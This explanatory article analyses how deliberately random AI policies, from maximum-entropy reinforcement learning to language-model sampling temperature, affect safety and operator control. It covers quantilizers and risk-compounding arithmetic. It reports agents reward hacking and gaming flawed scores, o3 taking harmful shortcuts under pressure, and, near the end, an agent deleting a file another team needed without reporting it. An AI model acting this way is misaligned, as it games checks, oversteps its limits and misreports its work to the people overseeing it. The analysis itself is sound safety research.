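# Safety and control costs of deploying deliberately random AI policies

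## Background: random policies and the two temperatures

A stochastic policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability and then draws one at random. Developers use such policies while an AI system is learning, because a system that never varies its behaviour can't learn whether another action would have worked better. Some also keep the randomness after release, on the theory that it protects against changed conditions or a goal that training got slightly wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, normally run this way, so their answers to a repeated question differ in wording and sometimes in substance.

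Leaving the randomness on has three drawbacks. The system will occasionally draw a harmful action it would otherwise have avoided, its behaviour is less predictable, and it does its task less well because some of the actions it draws are worse choices.

The loss of predictability is part of a wider loss of controllability, the operators' ability to predict, reproduce, interrupt and correct what the system does. If an engineer sees the system misbehave and reruns the same situation, it may behave well the second time. The engineer then has to work out whether the fault is gone or just didn't appear in that run.

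Estimating how much deliberately random policies reduce safety and control requires some concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score.

### Policies and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. An agent's policy maps its current state to an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over the run.

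A small grid world in *Viability of Future Actions* by Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) illustrates this. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff, and the right-hand column is the target. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Each move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target, and going over the cliff brings a penalty that the designers choose. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with a discount factor gamma, slightly below 1, that shrinks each step's reward relative to the one before.

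A policy for this world specifies how the agent acts on every square. A deterministic policy names one action per square, such as going right. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, which might be 90% for right, 8% for up, and 1% each for left and down. On a square directly above the cliff, the agent would then have a 1% chance of going over the edge each time it acts there.

The task itself usually doesn't require this randomness. As Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if the agent can see the full state, always taking the action with the highest long-run value is already optimal. But the best policy may have to be random when the agent can't see everything relevant.

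### Entropy and the maximum-entropy objective

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are in a given state:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

With two actions at 50% each, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, at 99% and 1% it is 0.056, and when one action is certain it is zero. Entropy does not fall in proportion to the probability of the less likely action. A policy that takes its second action only 1% of the time still has about 8% of the maximum entropy.

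Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent for entropy on top of the reward. The training objective is the expected value of

Σ gamma^t × (reward at step t + alpha × entropy of the policy at step t)

where alpha, the training temperature, sets how many points a unit of entropy is worth. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*. As alpha goes to zero the ordinary objective comes back. Haarnoja and colleagues also point out that dividing every reward by alpha does the same job as alpha itself. This has an awkward practical consequence: an alpha of 0.2 means nothing until one knows how big the rewards are. Two teams can both report 0.2 and have policies with wildly different amounts of randomness.

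Because the entropy term is inside the sum over time, the agent gains both by acting randomly now and by heading for states where it can act randomly later. In a fenced version of the cliff world, a barrier removes the fatal move, so a square beside the cliff has three moves instead of four, and its maximum entropy is ln 3 (1.10) instead of ln 4 (1.39). Massiani and colleagues found that the most probable path therefore bends away from the cliff as alpha rises, and takes longer to reach the target.

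The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, the softmax:

probability of action a = exp(q(a)/alpha) / Σ exp(q(b)/alpha), summing over all actions b

Here q(a), the action's soft value, is the expected return from taking that action now and following the best policy afterwards, plus alpha times the policy's total entropy along the way. A state's soft value is alpha × ln Σ exp(q/alpha), a smoothed version of the highest q among the actions available there.

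The softmax follows from balancing value against entropy. Suppose we shift a tiny amount of probability from the worse of two actions to the better one. Per unit of probability shifted, the expected soft value rises by the difference between the actions' soft values, and the entropy term falls by alpha times the log of the ratio of their probabilities (better to worse). At the optimum the gain and loss are equal, so the ratio is exp(difference/alpha).

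Suppose one action has a soft value 2 points above the other. The agent takes the worse action 12% of the time with alpha at 1, 27% with alpha at 2, and 1.8% with alpha at 0.5. The probability falls exponentially as the action gets worse. This improves on epsilon-greedy exploration, an older method that picks uniformly among all actions some fixed fraction of the time and so hits a disastrous action as often as a slightly inferior one. But the softmax probability never reaches zero, which is a problem for safety. Massiani and colleagues conclude that whatever finite penalty the designers attach to the cliff, the optimal policy still steps off it with some positive probability.

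### Training temperature and sampling temperature

The second temperature, the sampling temperature T, is applied after training. Operators raise each of the policy's learned probabilities to the power 1/T, then rescale them to sum to one. A T of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, a lower T shifts probability toward the most likely actions, and a higher T spreads it more evenly.

In the example with 12% and 88%, setting T to 0.5 squares both numbers, giving 0.014 and 0.776. After rescaling, the worse action's probability falls to 1.8%. In the softmax formula, applying T replaces exp(q/alpha) with exp(q/(alpha T)).

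This differs from training with a lower alpha, though it looks the same, because q hasn't changed. The soft values still include the expected future entropy, weighted by the alpha used in training. Retraining at a lower alpha would change that weight and therefore q itself. The two operations coincide only in a one-shot decision, where no later steps can add entropy. Much of what follows depends on this distinction.

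As T goes to zero, sampling turns into the mode policy, which always takes the trained policy's most probable action. Training with randomness and then switching it off in this way is called deterministic deployment, and Massiani and colleagues remark that developers often deploy the mode. But training at a high alpha still affects the mode policy, which in the cliff world still takes the long way round.

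In that case the leftover influence of alpha looks like caution, but it can also be plain error. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this with a toy problem in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. From the starting state, half of the possible actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a narrow band covering a tenth of the action range earns +1 and everything else earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. A competent agent goes to the good state and chooses an action in the band. With alpha at 1, though, the bad state is more attractive because the agent can act as randomly as possible there without losing reward. Ignoring the small discount, the bad state's soft value is about −0.3 and the good state's is about −0.6. In their experiments, soft actor-critic settled on actions that led to the bad state, while PPO, a common algorithm they ran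 without the maximum-entropy objective, found the ones that led to the good state.

By the formulas above, cooling the softmax policy from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raises its chance of going to the bad state from about 58% to about 95%, because its most likely action is the wrong one. Retraining at an alpha of 0.1 instead moves the soft values to about +0.84 for the good state and −0.93 for the bad one, which lowers the probability of the bad choice to about one in fifty million.

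This problem was designed to go wrong, so the 95% should not be read as typical. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more neutral example, with three states, two actions and a temperature that shrinks towards zero. When the same temperature was used for learning and acting, the policy in one state collapsed onto a single action, even though both actions there were equally good for the task. When the values were learned at a much lower temperature than the one used for acting, the policy split evenly between the two actions. This mismatch is the opposite of cooling at deployment, where the agent acts at the lower temperature, but it also shows that learning at one temperature and acting at another generally gives a different policy from using a single temperature for both.

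### Language models as policies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains how this fits the scheme above. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply adds that token to the end.

The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit z, and the sampler draws the next token from a softmax over z/T. This is the formula from the previous section with z in place of q/alpha, and *SCOPE-RL* (2025) writes it in the same terms of states and actions. When T is near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and is the same as the mode policy.

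Rafailov and colleagues prove that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft values for some reward function. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the reward function may be one that nobody chose. They acknowledge that it may not be smooth or well-behaved. The link to maximum-entropy training is closer for models that developers have tuned on human preferences. The usual objective for this tuning has a weight, beta, in alpha's position, but it rewards the model for staying close to a reference model (often an earlier version of itself) rather than for spreading out its probabilities. In the simplest case, the tuned probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/beta). A response that the reference model almost never gives therefore starts with a very low probability, whereas plain maximum-entropy training starts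 every action off equal.

The main practical difference from the grid world is the number of draws. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that picks the most likely token 99% of the time is nearly deterministic at each token, but it does so for every token in a 500-token response only 0.7% of the time.

Average entropy figures can hide details of those draws that an operator would want to know. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) defines a language model's policy entropy as the mean over all the tokens in a response, averaged again over prompts. A 500-token response with a mean of 0.014 could contain ten even coin-flips between two tokens and 490 certain tokens, or it could have a 0.2% chance of a slip at every token.

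Sampling temperature also acts on each token separately, so lowering it can make the most likely complete response less likely. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response beginning with A has a probability of 6%. B has only one continuation, so its response has a probability of 40% and is the most likely. At T = 0.5, the chance of starting with A rises to 69%, whereas squaring the probabilities of the complete responses and rescaling once would cut it to 18%. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes this difference to temperature sampling rescaling the probabilities at every token. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the more general pattern that, compared with sharpening whole responses, low-temperature sampling favours tokens with several unlikely completions over tokens with a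 few likely ones.

Lowering the per-token temperature has the same limitation as in the toy problem. It sharpens the policy's current choice without reassessing where that choice leads. Methods for sharpening whole responses exist, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the approximate samplers do not reach their target distribution within realistic computing budgets. Adjusting per-token temperature, by contrast, adds almost no computation to text generation.

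## Stating what the randomness is meant to protect against

Before choosing how much randomness to keep in a deployed policy, operators need to name the change or error the randomness is meant to protect against. Some of the claimed benefits of random policies come from behaviour learned in training and remain if the policy is deployed deterministically. Others require the policy to keep choosing actions at random after deployment.

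| Hoped-for protection | Source | Effect of switching the draws off |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't settle too early on a proxy goal | Variety during training | Little, if the benefit exists at all |
| The system stays out of danger when something disturbs its actions | Learned safety margin | The mode policy keeps the margin |
| The system succeeds when something blocks its usual route | Variety of routes in use | Only one route remains |
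| The system escapes from situations it can't tell apart | Random draws | Loss of the benefit, unless the system has memory |
| Opponents can't predict and exploit the system | Random draws | Loss of the benefit |
| The system avoids a high-scoring action that is secretly harmful | A draw from a trusted distribution | Loss of the benefit, unless one draw fixes the choice |

Most of these are called "robustness". Massiani and colleagues separate two meanings. A policy may keep earning a high return when the reward or the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) change, or it may keep out of failure states when noise disturbs its actions. A delivery robot on a wet floor might still arrive on time but knock over more people, in which case its return is robust to the change but its safety isn't. The grid world's detour around the cliff, which the mode policy keeps, is a safety margin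 against disturbed actions.

### Early commitment to a proxy goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with the coin always at the right end generally ran straight past it when the experimenters put it somewhere else. They still missed it less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin had some influence on their behaviour.

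An entropy bonus works against early commitment, in which training settles on whichever behaviour scores well first and stops trying alternatives. Suppose two behaviours have soft values only 0.1 apart. With alpha at 1, the policy splits between them 52% to 48%. With alpha at 0.1 the split is 73% to 27%, and with alpha at 0.01 the policy chooses the better one about 22,000 times as often. If the designers later find that the reward was slightly wrong and correct it in favour of the second behaviour, a policy that still takes that behaviour about half the time can shift to it quickly instead of having to discover it again.

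The problem with this argument is that the bonus applies to the policy's actions, not its goal. When the coin is always at the right end, "get the coin" and "go right" require the same button presses. A policy can have high entropy, jumping early on some runs and late on others, and still pursue only one of these goals. Random moves could help if they led the agent to a situation where the two goals require different actions. In CoinRun they can't, because the level's designer places the coin and the agent can't move it.

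Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy pursuing a proxy goal can easily get through training. For example, suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior in one training maze in 1,000, and that training stops once the policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.001 on average, so it passes. If the two goals call for different behavior in 90% of the mazes after release, and pursuing the proxy lowers the return by 0.5 in each of those, the same policy loses about 0.45 on average.

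The remedies with experimental support change the situations in which agents are trained. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level pursued coins placed anywhere in the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that repeatedly chooses the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Their agents pursued the proxy less often than agents trained on ordinary random mazes, though some still did. This method requires a reward that is also reliable in the rare mazes.

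None of this is evidence about entropy bonuses. They may lead to better goals, but this is a conjecture, and it is plausible only where the competing goals call for different actions during training. Even if it is true, the benefit comes during training, so it gives little reason to keep choosing actions at random after release. A released policy that splits evenly between a proxy and the intended goal will pursue the proxy half the time. This halves the damage if the mode policy would have pursued the proxy, but causes new damage if it would have pursued the intended goal.

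### An uncertain goal or a hidden state

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that random policies suit problems where the agent doesn't know exactly what the reward is. For example, a cookie might be in either of two jars. An agent that always opens the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one, while an agent that picks at random will eventually find it. They score a policy by the expected number of attempts it needs, which is 1 divided by its probability of choosing the correct jar. This number is infinite for a policy that never opens that jar.

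If the cookie is in the left jar with probability 90%, choosing a jar by coin flip each time takes two attempts on average. Opening the left jar 90% of the time also takes two (0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2), because the search takes ten attempts on average when the cookie is on the right. The best fixed probabilities for opening the jars are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, which gives 75% and 25% here and an average of 1.6 attempts. Maximum-entropy training at an alpha of 1 finds this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the probability that it holds the cookie. With any other reward, the trained policy is still optimal for some set of beliefs, but perhaps not for beliefs that anybody holds.

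An agent that remembers what it has tried beats all of these without randomness. It opens the left jar, then the right, and needs 1.1 attempts on average. Similarly, in Eysenbach and Levine's other example, where a physician tries one medication after another until the patient recovers, a sensible physician would not retry a drug that had failed. Counting attempts also assumes that a wrong attempt only wastes time, which is reasonable for jars but not for medicines.

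The same arithmetic applies to an agent that knows its goal but can't tell where it is. If two rooms look identical but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a memoryless deterministic policy makes the same move in both, so it leaves one room immediately and never leaves the other. A policy that picks left or right by coin flip leaves either room in two tries on average, and the chance that it is still inside after ten tries is about 0.1%.

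This benefit shrinks as the sampling temperature falls. At a temperature of 1, a policy that goes left 60% of the time needs 2.5 tries on average in the room with the exit on the right. At 0.5 it needs 3.25, at 0.1 it needs about 59, and at zero it never gets out. Here too, remembering the last move works better, because the agent tries one side, then the other, and averages 1.5 tries. Operators who want randomness for this reason should therefore first ask whether the system could keep a record of its failed attempts. A language model has the information it needs if its failed attempt is still in its prompt, though it may not use it well.

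### An adversary who chooses the reward

Randomness also makes an agent harder to exploit. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to anyone who notices. Eysenbach and Levine generalise this to a game in which an adversary looks at the policy and then picks the reward. They prove that, with alpha at 1, the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's worst-case return over all rewards of the form

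r′(a) = r(a) − ln q(a)

where r is the training reward and q is any assignment of probabilities to the actions.

The paper's example has two actions, with training rewards of 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time and gets at least 2.31 whatever reward the adversary picks from this set. Always taking the better action guarantees only 2. On the training reward, however, the maximum-entropy policy averages 1.73, while always taking the better action gets 2.

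A policy can have a guarantee of 2.31 and earn only 1.73 on its own training reward because the training reward isn't in the set of rewards the guarantee covers. Since q(a) is a probability, −ln q(a) is never negative, so with a finite list of actions the adversary can only raise rewards. It hurts the agent by raising them least for the actions the agent takes most often.

This is nearly the opposite of what safety requires. The dangerous error is an action that looks acceptable in training but does serious damage in reality, and the set contains no such case. If the second action is really worth −10, the random policy averages −1.23, while the deterministic policy still gets 2. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, define the set with a budget that lets rewards fall somewhat. But each point added to the budget lowers the guarantee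 by a point, so covering the second action's 11-point drop lowers the guarantee from 2.31 to about −8.7.

Raising alpha doesn't help either. The paper's appendix shows that, for a given training reward, a higher alpha makes the policy robust to fewer alternative rewards. It adds that robustness to more rewards isn't always desirable, because a policy that must be robust to every reward may have to do nothing.

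They also tested robustness to a wrong reward on four simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic and an ordinary algorithm both did well on the normal reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward. The worst-case reward was the normal reward minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action it took. On average, this adds up to the return plus the policy's entropy, which is very close to what soft actor-critic is trained to maximize. Any policy with little entropy will do badly on such a test, so the result confirms the mathematical derivation but gives little reason to expect protection against the mistakes designers actually make.

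### Changed dynamics

The main theorem of the 2021 paper concerns changes in the dynamics. For a positive reward and a run of T steps, the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics is at least

T × exp(J)

where J is the maximum-entropy objective in the original environment, computed with a modified reward. The modified reward is the logarithm of the original one divided by T, plus the entropy of the next state. A policy with a high J therefore has a floor under its return.

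The set again gives the adversary a budget, which it uses up by making likely transitions unlikely. It can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. The budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the run, so a more random policy is protected against larger changes. In one worked example, the adversary shifts the outcome of every step by some distance and raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 1.4. Each step uses half the square of the shift, plus about 5.65. A budget of 10 per step therefore covers shifts of up to about 3 units, and a budget of 5 covers none. By Eysenbach and Levine's calculation, a shift without extra noise would use an infinite budget, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

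They acknowledge other limits. Computing the modified reward requires knowing how random the environment is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere. They also say that the set of changes the guarantee covers differs from the sets engineers normally use in robust control, and that they don't know whether the protection extends to those. Finally, maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, so a team that runs soft actor-critic on its own reward gets a guarantee about a different reward.

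The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with an entropy bonus often got the puck around it, while the deterministic policy from standard training almost always hit it. In another, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure looked for the worst place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly, only the maximum-entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. When the experimenters knocked the puck sideways partway through a run, only the policy with the largest alpha they tried withstood the bigger knocks, so a little entropy may give no protection.

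In a navigation task, the learned policy was nearly deterministic beside penalized obstacles and more random in open space. A standard policy with the same amount of noise added everywhere could also get past a new obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized areas. So if operators want variety, a policy that learned where to be random is better than one with noise added afterwards.

Eysenbach and Levine attribute these results to the variety of routes, some of which still work after the change. The policy has to sample to get this benefit, since the mode policy always uses the same route. The size of the benefit depends on how the obstacle is placed. Suppose there are ten equally good routes and an obstacle blocks three. A policy that picks a route at random succeeds 70% of the time. A deterministic policy either always succeeds or always fails, but if the obstacle is placed at random, its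 route also has a 70% chance of being open. Randomness raises the success rate only if something tends to block the deterministic policy's route in particular, or if the system can try again after a failure.

The pushing experiment also changed both the training and the use of random draws, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have remained if the experimenters had run the mode of the maximum-entropy policy.

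### Quantilizers

The strongest safety case for randomness comes from the quantilizer, which doesn't rely on an entropy bonus. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this agent as a safer alternative to one that maximises its score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how the designers first choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions people take when doing the job. The agent then ranks these actions by its own score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that fraction.

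Discarding nine tenths of a trusted distribution over actions and rescaling the rest makes any action at most ten times as likely. In general, keeping a fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely, so expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose skilled workers cause a $1 million accident in one job out of 10,000, for an expected harm of $100 per job. A quantilizer with q set to 0.1 causes the accident in at most one job out of 1,000, for an expected harm of at most $1,000 per job. Lowering q to 0.01 raises these limits to one job in 100 and $10,000. The limits hold even if the method that causes the accident has the highest score, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time. At a q of 0.0001, the limit on the probability of an accident is 100%, so it gives no protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple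 from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while raising the risk of a failure, which may come suddenly.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The trusted distribution really is safe on average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that hidden benefits can spoil this. If ordinary actions also do some good that the score leaves out, that good can cancel harm in the average and conceal it. With q at 0.1, the guaranteed performance drops by nine times the largest such benefit.
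- The agent draws a whole plan at once. If it keeps the top half of the distribution at each of ten steps, the multipliers compound and the limit becomes 1,024 times the original harm.
- The number of uses is limited. At one accident per 1,000 jobs, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 independent jobs is 63%.

A maximum-entropy policy has no comparable guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with many actions, say 100. One leads to a good state with a true reward just under 1. The other 99 lead to a bad state with a true reward of 0, which a faulty sensor reports as 1. A softmax policy goes to the bad state at least 99% of the time at any temperature, because it spreads its probability over actions and nearly all of them lead there. An agent that chooses between the two high-scoring states with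 equal probability goes to the bad one half the time.

Tuning a language model to stay close to a reference model caps the multiplier only loosely. The cap is exp(range of rewards/beta), by the formula in the background section. If rewards span one point and beta is 0.1, a harmful response can become 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, compared with ten times for a quantilizer with q at 0.1.

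Everitt and colleagues also work out how much a quantilizing agent could lose to faulty rewards. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with a high enough observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states report a false reward, it loses no more than about 6% of the maximum reward in the long run, whereas a maximiser can lose nearly all of it. The proof requires that the agent can leave or stay in any state and has plenty of good states to choose from. Visiting every state first is also unsafe if some of them are dangerous. Randomising helps because a maximiser seeks out states with false rewards. As they point out, it would achieve nothing if the false rewards fell on states at random.

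Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score measured how far a simulated hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers learned from a sample of human play and only approximated the distribution in the theory, as any practical version would.

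A quantilizer needs a random draw, but not a new one for every use. If the trusted distribution is over whole policies, the operators can draw one policy, test it, and run it deterministically from then on. The expected harm is the same, but a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident in every job becomes a one-in-1,000 chance of having drawn a policy that causes the accident every time. Testing is much more likely to catch such a policy than an accident that happens once in 1,000 jobs.

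## Estimating how often a rare harmful action will be taken

The 63% chance of an accident in the quantilizer example comes from a formula that applies to any stochastic policy. If each draw has a probability p of being harmful, it has a probability 1 − p of being harmless. The chance that n independent draws are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − p)^n

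When p is small, the probability of at least one harmful action is close to 1 − exp(−np), where np is the expected number of harmful actions. This probability is about 10% when np is 0.1, 63% when np is 1, and 95% when np is 3.

Whether operators should look at this chance or at np depends on whether the harm can be undone. The owner of a warehouse robot that sometimes drops boxes only needs the expected number of drops and the price of a box. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, good behaviour afterwards doesn't bring the data back, so the operator needs to know the chance that this ever happens. In *SafeTAC*, Kim, Heo and Oh object to soft actor-critic because its optimal policy can sample unnecessary actions, some of which lead to situations the agent can't get out of.

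An action can make failure unavoidable well before any damage is visible. For example, a car heading for a wall will crash once its brakes can no longer stop it in time. Massiani and colleagues therefore focus on actions that turn an avoidable failure into an unavoidable one. They call a policy delta-safe if it never gives any single action of this kind a probability above delta. The limit applies to each action separately, so three such actions in the same state can have a combined probability of three times delta. If three are available at every step, a delta of 0.1% allows a 95% chance of failure over 1,000 steps.

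### When the draws are not independent

Suppose a harmful action has an average probability of 0.35% per step. If the draws are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has a 97% chance of containing at least one. Now suppose that one run in ten has a probability of 3.5% per step, and the other nine carry no risk. The average is still 0.35% per step, or 3.5 expected harmful actions per run, but only about 10% of runs now contain any, and those contain about 35 each.

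For irreversible harm, this is a big improvement for an operator who does a single run, but an operator who does 50 runs still has a 99% chance that at least one of them goes wrong.

In the extreme case, a single random draw determines every action, as when operators draw one policy and use it for every job. If 1,000 identical robots in the same state act on one shared random number, the chance that any of them takes the harmful action is 0.35%, compared with 97% if each robot draws its own.

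Risk can also vary between steps while the draws stay independent. The chance of at least one harmful action is then 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability of harm at step i. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this version for language models, with one p_i for each query. Putting the average probability into the simpler formula slightly understates the risk. If ten of 1,000 steps carry a 35% risk each and the rest carry none, the chance of at least one harmful action is 98.7%, but the simpler formula gives 97%.

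The product formula also works for dependent draws if p_i is the probability of harm at step i given that nothing harmful has happened so far. The result then depends on any build-up of risk before the first harmful action, but not on what happens afterwards. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which an agent's safe approach keeps failing while a harmful shortcut works. OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful option 2.2% of the time without pressure and 10.5% of the time under the most pressure. Over 20 independent tasks, the probability of at least one harmful choice would be 36% at the first rate and 89% at the second. An operator who used the rate measured without pressure would greatly underestimate the risk under pressure.

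### The same policy at different sampling temperatures

For example, a policy might choose among three actions at every step: A, with a soft value of 1.0; B, with 0.9; and C, which is harmful, with −4. The policy was trained at temperature 1, and the operators change only the sampling temperature T, so the values stay fixed.

At T = 1, the exponentials of the three values are 2.72, 2.46 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 52% for A, 47% for B and 0.35% for C. Over 1,000 steps, C has a 97% chance of occurring at least once.

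At T = 0.5, C's probability falls to 0.0025% per step, and its chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 steps falls to 2.5%. A and B have probabilities of about 55% and 45%. Halving the temperature has made the harmful action about 140 times rarer and barely changed the balance between the two good ones. C's probability relative to A's is exp(−5/T), while B's relative to A's is exp(−0.1/T), so lowering the temperature has a much larger effect on an action whose value is far below A's.

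The improvement is limited even in this favourable case, since the chance of at least one C at T = 0.5 is back up to 92% over 100,000 steps. Raising T to 2 makes C more likely, with a probability of 4% per step and a 98% chance of occurring within 100 steps.

The bigger problem is that the example assumes C's learned value is correct. If the reward didn't account for the damage C does, training could give C a value of 0.8 or 1.1 even though the damage is the same. The table shows C's probability per step.

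| Learned value of C | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.35% | 0.0025% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 0.8 | 30% | 27% | 9% | Zero |
| 1.1 | 37% | 40% | 67% | 100% |

If C has a value of 0.8, it is only slightly worse than the other two actions, and its probability is still 9% at a temperature of 0.1. The policy then has a 61% chance of taking C at least once in ten steps. Reducing C's probability to the 0.0025% of the earlier example would require lowering the temperature to about 0.019, where A has a probability of more than 99% and the policy has hardly any variety left. If C has a value of 1.1, it is the top-rated action, so lowering the temperature makes it more likely.

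Lowering the temperature T can make a harmful action more likely even when it isn't the highest-rated action. A small reduction in T raises the probability of every action whose value is above the policy's current average. Suppose A is worth 1.0, the harmful action has a learned value of 0.95, and ten useless actions are worth 0. The harmful action's probability rises from 17% at T = 1 to 38% at T = 0.1, because cooling mostly removes the useless actions. A's small lead has a large effect only at much lower temperatures, and at T = 0.01 the harmful action's probability is down to 0.7%.

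Lowering the sampling temperature therefore makes harmful actions rarer if the policy scores them low, but more common if it scores them highest. This protects well against slips but poorly against a proxy goal, which leads to harmful actions that scored well in training. Operators who can measure the rate of harm at two temperatures can get some idea of which problem they have. A rate that falls sharply as T falls suggests slips, while one that stays level or rises suggests that training has overrated the harmful action.

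Kim and colleagues propose using Tsallis entropy instead, a family of measures with an adjustable index that includes ordinary entropy when the index is 1. When the index is 2, the entropy is 1 − Σ p(a)², and an action's probability under the best policy falls linearly with its value until it reaches exactly zero. With an entropy weight of 1, the original three values give A 52.5%, B 47.5% and C 0%. This policy has almost as much variety as the softmax policy at T = 1, without the 97% chance of disaster. But if C's learned value is 0.8, its probability is 28%, so this method doesn't help with misjudged actions either.

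They report close to zero violations of the safety limit in simulation and on a real robot. Their method also limited the worst-case cost and changed several other parts of the training, so the change of entropy can't explain the whole result. Their policies are mixtures of bell curves over continuous actions, which never completely rule out any action.

### Cliff walking: learning to allow for one's own slips

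The three-action example holds the values fixed, but a learner can account for its own randomness when it estimates them. The standard textbook example is cliff walking, an earlier environment similar to the cliff world in the background section. The agent has to get from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right, with a cliff in between. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for falling, which also puts it back at the start. While learning, the agent makes a random move 10% of the time, or 2.5% for each of the four directions.

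The shortest route runs along the edge, past ten squares where a random move down is fatal. The compounding formula gives about a 22% chance of falling along this stretch, which lowers the average score by about 22 points. A route one row higher takes only two extra moves. The agent must then slip twice to fall, and if it steps back up after the first slip, the risk is about 0.6% per crossing.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two common learning methods, choose different routes. Q-learning values each move as if the agent will make the best possible move at every later step. Under that assumption the agent never falls, so the route along the edge scores two points higher. Sarsa values each move using the move the agent actually makes next, including random slips, so it takes falls into account and learns a longer route further from the edge. Massiani and colleagues describe Q-learning's route as optimal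 but not robust. As long as the slips continue, Q-learning's route also earns less than Sarsa's. If the slips gradually fade to zero, both methods end up with the edge route, which is then the best one.

A policy is therefore most dangerous when its values are calculated for less randomness than it actually has. This happens if a team trains a policy to act without slips and then adds noise for variety, or if operators raise T above its training level. The opposite mismatch does much less harm here. A policy that learned to allow for slips but no longer makes them wastes two moves.

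Cliff walking also shows that the n in the formula partly depends on the policy, because n should count only the steps on which a harmful action is available. If action C were available on ten of the 1,000 steps, the chance of the policy taking it at least once at T = 1 would be 3.5% instead of 97%. An estimate therefore requires measuring both how often the policy gets into risky situations and how often it then takes the harmful action.

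### Misconduct rates in current AI agents

For language-model agents, nobody has a list of soft values to put into the formula, but there are measured rates per run. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that partly measures reward hacking, in which an agent games the check on its work without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

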